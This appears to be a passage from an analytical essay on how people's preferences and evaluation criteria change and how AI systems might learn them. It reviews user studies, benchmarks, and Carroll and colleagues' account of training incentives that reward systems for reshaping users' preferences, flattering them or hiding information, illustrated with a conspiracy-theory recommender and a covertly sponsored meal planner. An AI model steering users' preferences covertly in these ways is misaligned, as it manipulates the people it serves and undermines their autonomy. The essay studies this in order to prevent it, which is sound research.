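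Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine their criteria before grading outputs, and suspect that criteria might never settle, however long people grade. Their study can't establish that, because it had only nine participants, who each used the tool for at most 40 minutes and had volunteered by answering a Twitter post about this problem.

The same pattern appeared in *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which gave 15 practitioners six evaluation tasks each and recorded 131 evaluations. Participants made their criteria more specific or more general, and sometimes changed their own judgements of the outputs. But they were working with an AI evaluator that explained its verdicts, so a participant who changed a judgement may have noticed something new or may have deferred to the evaluator. Participants also averaged only about one and a half evaluations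 per task, which left little time for their standards to drift and settle.

### Drift or overfitting

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separated the criteria people write before seeing any outputs from those they write afterwards. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had received nutrition advice or help with maths. Each read three requests to a language model, such as one for advice about a breakfast cereal, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers to each request and added to or revised their criteria. Five language models did the same.

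The table shows the average number of criteria per participant or model for some of the nutrition themes. The "after" columns count only new or revised criteria.

| Theme | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after | Models, before | Models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
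| Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Understandable wording | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Visual layout | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording beforehand and an average of 4.2 afterwards. They presumably cared about clear advice all along but didn't think to mention it until they read something unclear. They wrote fewer criteria about follow-up questions afterwards, but may still have cared about those, because earlier criteria they left unchanged weren't counted again.

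Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real drift and how much is overfitting. In machine learning, a model overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. People may similarly write criteria that suit the outputs in front of them and little else. For instance, after seeing an answer that began by saying a cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added the criterion that an answer should say right away whether a product is ideal. Experts, lay users and language models all tended to write criteria about things already in the answers.

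The language models' criteria also changed when they saw the answers, though the models presumably weren't discovering what they wanted to eat. So criteria can change without someone discovering anything about their own preferences.

But copying can't explain everything the human participants did, because they also wrote criteria about mistakes and omissions, which the models generally did not. After one answer recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added that answers should include neither. One model generated a criterion calling for an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted answers to leave that term out.

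Even with these additions, the dietitian may have been reminded of what she wanted rather than discovering it. She almost certainly knew about paleo diets already and had a low opinion of them. Her first list of criteria was incomplete, as most general rules are, because nobody lists every diet that an adviser should avoid. This fits the idea of treating stated preferences as defaults, but there is no sign that her tastes changed.

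Szymanski and colleagues couldn't separate drift from overfitting because everyone who worked on a request saw the same three answers. A further study could show half the participants one set of answers and half another, then ask everyone to grade a third set. If a person's revised criteria predicted her grades on the third set better than her original criteria, she would have learned something general about what she wanted. If they did no better, they probably described only the answers she had seen. Testing this properly would take more than ten experts and ten lay users.

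### Building standards from the examples

If people can't list their criteria in advance, a system could derive them from the examples instead. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, do this with Attune, a system for scoring records such as student essays or descriptions of patients. A language model compares about a quarter of all possible pairs of records and gives reasons for each verdict. Attune turns the reasons into a list of criteria, and then assigns scores that contradict the verdicts as little as possible:

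$$\min \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if the scores contradict verdict *i* and 0 if they don't. The weight *w*ᵢ is twice as large for a tie as for a win. The user can drag a record to a different score, and Attune then keeps that score fixed and finds the best scores for the other records.

This is very close to conservative revision, since Attune accepts the correction and drops as few old comparisons as it can. It also shows how a system could avoid the tie in Grüne-Yanoff's restaurant example. Suppose Attune has ranked Afghan over Bangladeshi over Chinese on a scale of 1 to 3, and the woman now prefers Chinese to Afghan. That statement alone doesn't show which restaurant she has changed her mind about, but moving one of them does. If she drags Chinese up to 3, Attune drops two comparisons and keeps Afghan over Bangladeshi. If she drags Afghan down to 1, it keeps Bangladeshi over Chinese.

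However, Attune reduces the number of comparisons a language model makes, not the number the user makes. In the technical tests, Chopra and colleagues took the corrections from expert labels that never changed. Adding one correct example for each score raised Attune's accuracy from 18% to 43% on essays, but only from 60% to 63% on patients and from 56% to 57% on the relevance of products. These results show how well corrections spread to other records when the standard is stable, but they can't show how well the method would work for someone whose standard is changing.

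Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation also used the system for 35 to 40 minutes. Five of them added one or two criteria, and five removed one to three. A surgeon, for example, added age after noticing that blood loss is more dangerous for a child than for an adult. After first inspecting the list of criteria, participants rarely went back to it and spent most of their time adjusting scores and the rules that combined the criteria.

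This result is very different from the one in the EvalGen study. Attune's criteria came from comparisons across the whole collection, so participants may have met fewer surprises later. They may also have trusted a plausible list too quickly and stopped looking for what was missing. Chopra and colleagues don't compare the two tools, so either explanation could be right. They acknowledge that Attune can find only criteria on which the records differ. It would never produce a criterion about turmeric from a collection of the woman's past dinners, because none of them contained it.

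### Simulated users with nothing left to discover

Many researchers now test preference learning on simulated users, which are much cheaper than people. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can uncover preferences that a user hasn't mentioned. A copy of GPT-4o plays a user with up to three fixed preferences, such as avoiding spicy food. The model under test can ask one question per turn, and after each turn it gives its best answer to the user's request. It succeeds if another copy of GPT-4o judges that the answer satisfies every preference.

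Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. In one conversation about restaurants in Mumbai, GPT-4o-mini uncovered the user's preference about spicy food with its third question, which was about dietary restrictions. A smaller model asked about regional cooking and didn't uncover the preference until its fifth question. All the models tested are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the study's design.

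Tsaknakis and colleagues compare the task to Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other guesses it. The comparison fits someone who avoids spicy food and hasn't said so, but not the woman before she hears of turmeric, because she has nothing in mind yet for the planner to guess. The judge also checks the answer only against the original list, so suggesting something the user would come to love earns no credit. A system trained to do well on this test could become very good at drawing out known preferences without ever helping anyone find new ones.

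*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying preferences that develop over time. Its benchmark, RealPref, has 100 synthetic users with 13 preferences each. Ten of each user's preferences begin with a particular event. In the hardest conversations, a user may be willing to try something in an early session, then try it, and reveal her new preference only through later remarks. The models did worse when users expressed preferences indirectly like this and when conversations were longer.

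This is a reasonable test of whether a system can notice that a preference has formed. But a language model wrote both the events and the resulting preferences, so Guo and colleagues can't learn from these users how people react to discoveries. Users also tend to have no preference yet in the early sessions, so the system has preferences to add but few to withdraw.

Li and colleagues had already found a limit to such simulations when they repeated their interviews with GPT-4 playing people from short descriptions. The methods that worked best on simulated people also tended to work best on real ones when the subject was articles or email addresses, but not when it was stealing bread. Stealing bread was also one of the two subjects on which real participants said the chatbot had raised more new issues. With only three subjects, the overlap could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to be careful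 about using simulated users to study discovery.

### Judging the old examples again

None of these studies systematically asked people to repeat their old judgements after a new possibility had come up. The EvalGen participants who changed earlier grades did so on their own initiative. In a fairly simple experiment, people could grade 20 outputs from the tweet task. Half the people would then see an output that raises the question about "Nike" and "#Nike", and the other half would see one more ordinary output. Everyone would then grade the original 20 again without seeing their first grades, so that nobody could copy them to be consistent.

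The second group is necessary because people don't grade perfectly consistently. If that group changed 2 grades out of 20 on average, and those who had seen the hashtag output changed 5, only 3 of the changes would be due to the discovery. The researchers should also ask people to choose between pairs of the old outputs, since a change in grades could just mean that people had changed their pass mark.

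Outputs without hashtags would provide the clearest test of fixed tastes. If the discovery also changed people's preferences among these outputs, which it has nothing to do with, that would contradict both invariant risk preferences and Dietrich's rule for unaffected outcomes. If only preferences about outputs with hashtags changed, a system could withdraw its old default for those cases and keep it for the rest. Conservative revision would predict that people change only the comparisons they must to stay consistent, even if that means treating two outputs with the same hashtag problem differently.

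## Telling discovery from influence

The meal planner asks the woman whether she has tried turmeric in soup, which tells her about a dish she may love. But the planner's maker might have a deal with a spice company to sell turmeric. She could come to prefer turmeric soup to fish in either case, and her orders would look the same.

One way to tell informing from steering is to ask what the system hides. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective. This definition covers steering people under a secret deal with a spice company, but not pressure from a seller who openly wants a sale. It is unclear whether the definition covers a system that learned to change people's tastes without anyone intending it.

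### The holiday and the market

Cadilhac and colleagues discuss two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In one, a man is excited about a holiday and can book it now or wait until morning. If he waits, there is a 50% chance he will no longer think it is worth the price. In the other, a man at a market is sure that the goods are never worth what the hawkers ask. He can refuse to listen, or he can listen and run a 50% risk that they will talk him into buying. Intuitively, the first man should wait and the second should refuse to listen.

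Yet the two decision trees are identical. Each man can act on his present preference, or do something that has an even chance of reversing it. Getting what he prefers is worth 1 and getting the opposite is worth 0. Acting now is worth 1 and the alternative is worth 0.5 if we judge by his original preference, but both are worth 1 if we judge by whatever he prefers when he finally chooses. So no rule based only on the tree can recommend waiting for the holiday but refusing to listen at the market.

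Cadilhac and colleagues think the problem is that the trees give values only to final results, whereas people also care what kind of chooser they are. Both men want to avoid acting on impulse. Cadilhac and colleagues therefore add a preference for being reasonable to their CP-nets, which are graphs that record which preferences depend on which others. A man who wants to be reasonable prefers to wait if he currently wants to buy, and prefers not to listen if he doesn't want to buy.

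This gives the intuitive answers, but only because Cadilhac and colleagues write them into the graph. It doesn't explain why a reasonable person trusts a night's sleep more than a hawker. The source of the change seems to matter too. If a rival travel company spent the evening phoning the first man with scare stories about his resort, waiting would look less wise. If the second man could talk to a friend who knew about the goods, listening would look sensible, even with the same 50% chance of changing his mind.

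### Which version of a person a system serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain how training can reward a system for changing people's preferences even if nobody intends it to. In their model, each action *a* affects both the state of the world *s* and the person's cognitive state *θ*, which includes anything that affects her evaluations. The same event can have a different reward under a different *θ*. To score a system over *H* steps, someone has to decide which *θ* to use at each step:

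$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob rates seeing them at −100 and not seeing them at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing them at 100 and not seeing them at −100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original views. The table gives the totals over three steps and the training method each way of scoring most resembles.

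| Whose ratings count | Always show them | Never show them | Similar training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 100 | 30 | Recommender systems trained on clicks |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 30 | Language models trained on ratings of finished answers |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 30 | Fitting a reward model once, then optimising it |

Scoring by Bob's ratings at each moment gives −100 + 100 + 100 for always showing him the theories, so the system does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring by his final ratings ignores his initial objection and favours converting him even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this incentive could help explain why language models flatter people or hide information from them. The match with real training methods depends on simplifying assumptions.

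Even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that 100 points for one version of Bob can make up for the 100 that another version loses. Philosophers dispute such comparisons.

Using Bob's initial ratings protects him here, but it can also lock preferences in. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when engineers fitted the reward model, the system would keep showing him the theories and would win him back if he lost interest. Refitting the model might not help, because by then he would ask for more. Similarly, if engineers always scored a meal planner by "fish over soup", it would lose points once the woman started ordering turmeric soup, so it would score best by never mentioning turmeric.

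Initial ratings can even reward a system for changing someone's initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Shortening the period over which a system plans removes some of these incentives. Under moment-by-moment ratings, converting Bob scores 0 over two steps, while leaving him alone scores 20. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so a shorter planning period makes it more attractive.

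### Objectives that try to avoid bad influence

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the three in the table, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. One objective uses the preferences a person would have had without the system. This allows for natural change, but the system doesn't help people improve beyond that, and it still pushes the reluctant poet into poetry. Another forbids any policy that changes how the person's preferences develop, which often leaves inaction as the only option.

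Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction. It chooses one of these for which no allowed alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. The system could influence someone, but only in ways that every version of that person would accept. ParetoUD recommends doing nothing in Bob's case.

That seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges now, but once she has exercised she will want them, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. An objective that uses only the numbers can't produce both results, just as a rule based only on Spohn's trees can't distinguish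 the holiday from the market.

Discovery raises a further problem because the model assumes that every version of a person can rate every outcome. Bob knew about conspiracy theories and disliked them, but the woman had no rating of turmeric soup before she heard of turmeric, so ParetoUD cannot compare the soup with inaction from her earlier point of view.

### Preferences that change but cannot be influenced

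Another approach is to assume the system can't affect what a person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who share the same reward. In each round, the human has a preference that only she can see and takes an action, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Over many rounds, the paper's algorithms guarantee an average reward that approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

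The human's preference can change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the first round. If the woman is going to prefer soup on the tenth evening, she will prefer it whatever the assistant served on the first nine. So the assistant can neither talk her into liking soup nor help her discover that she likes it.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also show why they need this assumption. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals, and she and the assistant earn a point when it identifies her preference. In hindsight, the best strategies would have identified the two most common preferences every time, earning at least 2/3 of a point per round. But an opponent who chooses each preference after studying the earlier rounds can hold the pair to 1/2 a point per round, at least 1/6 less than those strategies would have earned, however long they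 play.

This is a worst case, because the opponent picks whichever preference is hardest to communicate, whereas a woman whose tastes respond to her meal planner isn't trying to defeat it. The result shows that the guarantee doesn't extend to every way preferences could respond to an assistant, but it leaves open whether a weaker assumption about people would be enough.

### Whether an assistant can be neutral

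Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that interaction always shapes preferences, so designers should govern a system's influence instead of aiming for neutrality. Even asking people what they want can affect the answer. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about survival rates than when they read about death rates, although the probabilities were the same. Similarly, a menu has to list some dish first, and the order can affect what people choose.

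Designers may still be able to make a system more neutral. A doctor, for example, can give both the survival rate and the death rate. A waiter has to read out the specials in some order, but one who earns commission on the soup has a reason to start with it every night. The restaurant can remove that reason by not paying the commission. Similarly, engineers may be unable to stop a system from affecting people's preferences, but they can try not to reward it for doing so.

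Carroll and colleagues also distinguish influence from an incentive to influence. A system influences someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best for it has this effect. This definition of an incentive is too broad for the reply about the waiter, because it includes changes that are only side effects of good service. The reply depends on the narrower question of whether the system scores higher *because* the person's preferences changed.

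Comparing an action with doing nothing is also a poor way to judge whether influence is welcome. If the woman would never otherwise have heard of turmeric, mentioning it counts as influence and staying silent doesn't, even if she then never finds a dish she would love.

Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on influence. A system shouldn't create conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper values, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. She should endorse the result at the end, and the system should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. They also limit how far it can move her preferences:

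$$\Delta_t = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here *d* measures the distance between the preferences she is expected to have at time *t* under the system's policy *π* and under a baseline policy *π*₀. *B* limits the total over time, and *δ*max limits the distance at any one time. Such limits could help prevent what *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of a user's preferences through long interaction.

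But the formula can penalise an honest suggestion. Suppose that hearing about turmeric permanently moves the woman's preferences by 0.1, and the limit *B* is 3. Because the distance counts again at every dinner, she reaches the limit after 30 dinners, although the planner mentioned turmeric only once. If the baseline instead included a friend who would have told her about turmeric at the same time, the suggestion would not count towards the limit.

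Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They also acknowledge that their framework doesn't specify which changes count as improvements. The choice of baseline therefore settles much of what the formula was supposed to determine.

### Three tests on one bowl of soup

Suppose the planner puts turmeric soup at the top of the menu and claims, without good evidence, that it prevents colds. The planner's maker secretly earns money from a spice company. The woman orders the soup, enjoys it, and comes to prefer it to fish. There are at least three ways to test whether this change in preference was a discovery.

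**Would she endorse how the planner presented it?** Someone could tell her about the payment and the weak evidence, then ask whether she minds. She probably would mind, though people differ in how much influence they welcome. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. If she objects, the planner behaved badly, but she may still love the soup. Approval given only afterwards would be weak evidence, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of what happened to him.

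Asking her beforehand would be better. She can't approve a suggestion about turmeric before she has heard of it, but she can set general terms, such as "suggest unfamiliar dishes, but tell me if anyone is paying you". Like the man's refusal to listen to hawkers, these terms express a preference about how she makes choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't explicitly represent such preferences.

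The planner could test whether menu order affects the diner's choice by moving the soup. If she chose it 80% of the time when it came first and 75% when it came last, its position would matter little. If she chose it only 30% of the time when it came last, position would explain much of her apparent preference. This test could miss other influences, such as a false health claim that works just as well wherever the soup appears. An order effect also doesn't show that anyone tried to steer her, because order can sway someone who likes two dishes about equally.

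This test is also limited because the woman can't go back to not knowing about turmeric. To see whether the order of discovery matters, researchers would have to introduce the soup and the health claim in different orders to different people. Group averages could still hide individual changes, as they could in the studies of interviews by language models.

**Does the change survive reflection?** The planner could correct the health claim, disclose the payment, and wait a few days before offering her a choice between fish and turmeric soup, without recommending either. If she went back to fish, her preference for the soup probably depended on the claim. If she still chose the soup, that would be good evidence that she likes it, because she can judge the taste for herself. Reflection is less reliable for Bob, because his new beliefs would affect how he reflects. Kanwal and Tran's requirement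 that a person endorse the result at the end has the same weakness, so it also needs their limits on influence and false beliefs.

If the woman still prefers the soup after reflection, the learner should accept her preference and the planner should serve the soup, even though the planner introduced it badly. Withholding a dish she prefers would make things worse for her. But engineers shouldn't reward the planner for her new enjoyment. If fish is worth 2 to her and turmeric soup is worth 3, that reward would add a point to the planner's score at every later dinner for a tactic that included a false claim. Engineers could instead score the introduction separately, by whether it followed the terms she had set. If she returns to fish, the learner should withdraw the preference "turmeric soup over fish" and keep its older records of her choices.
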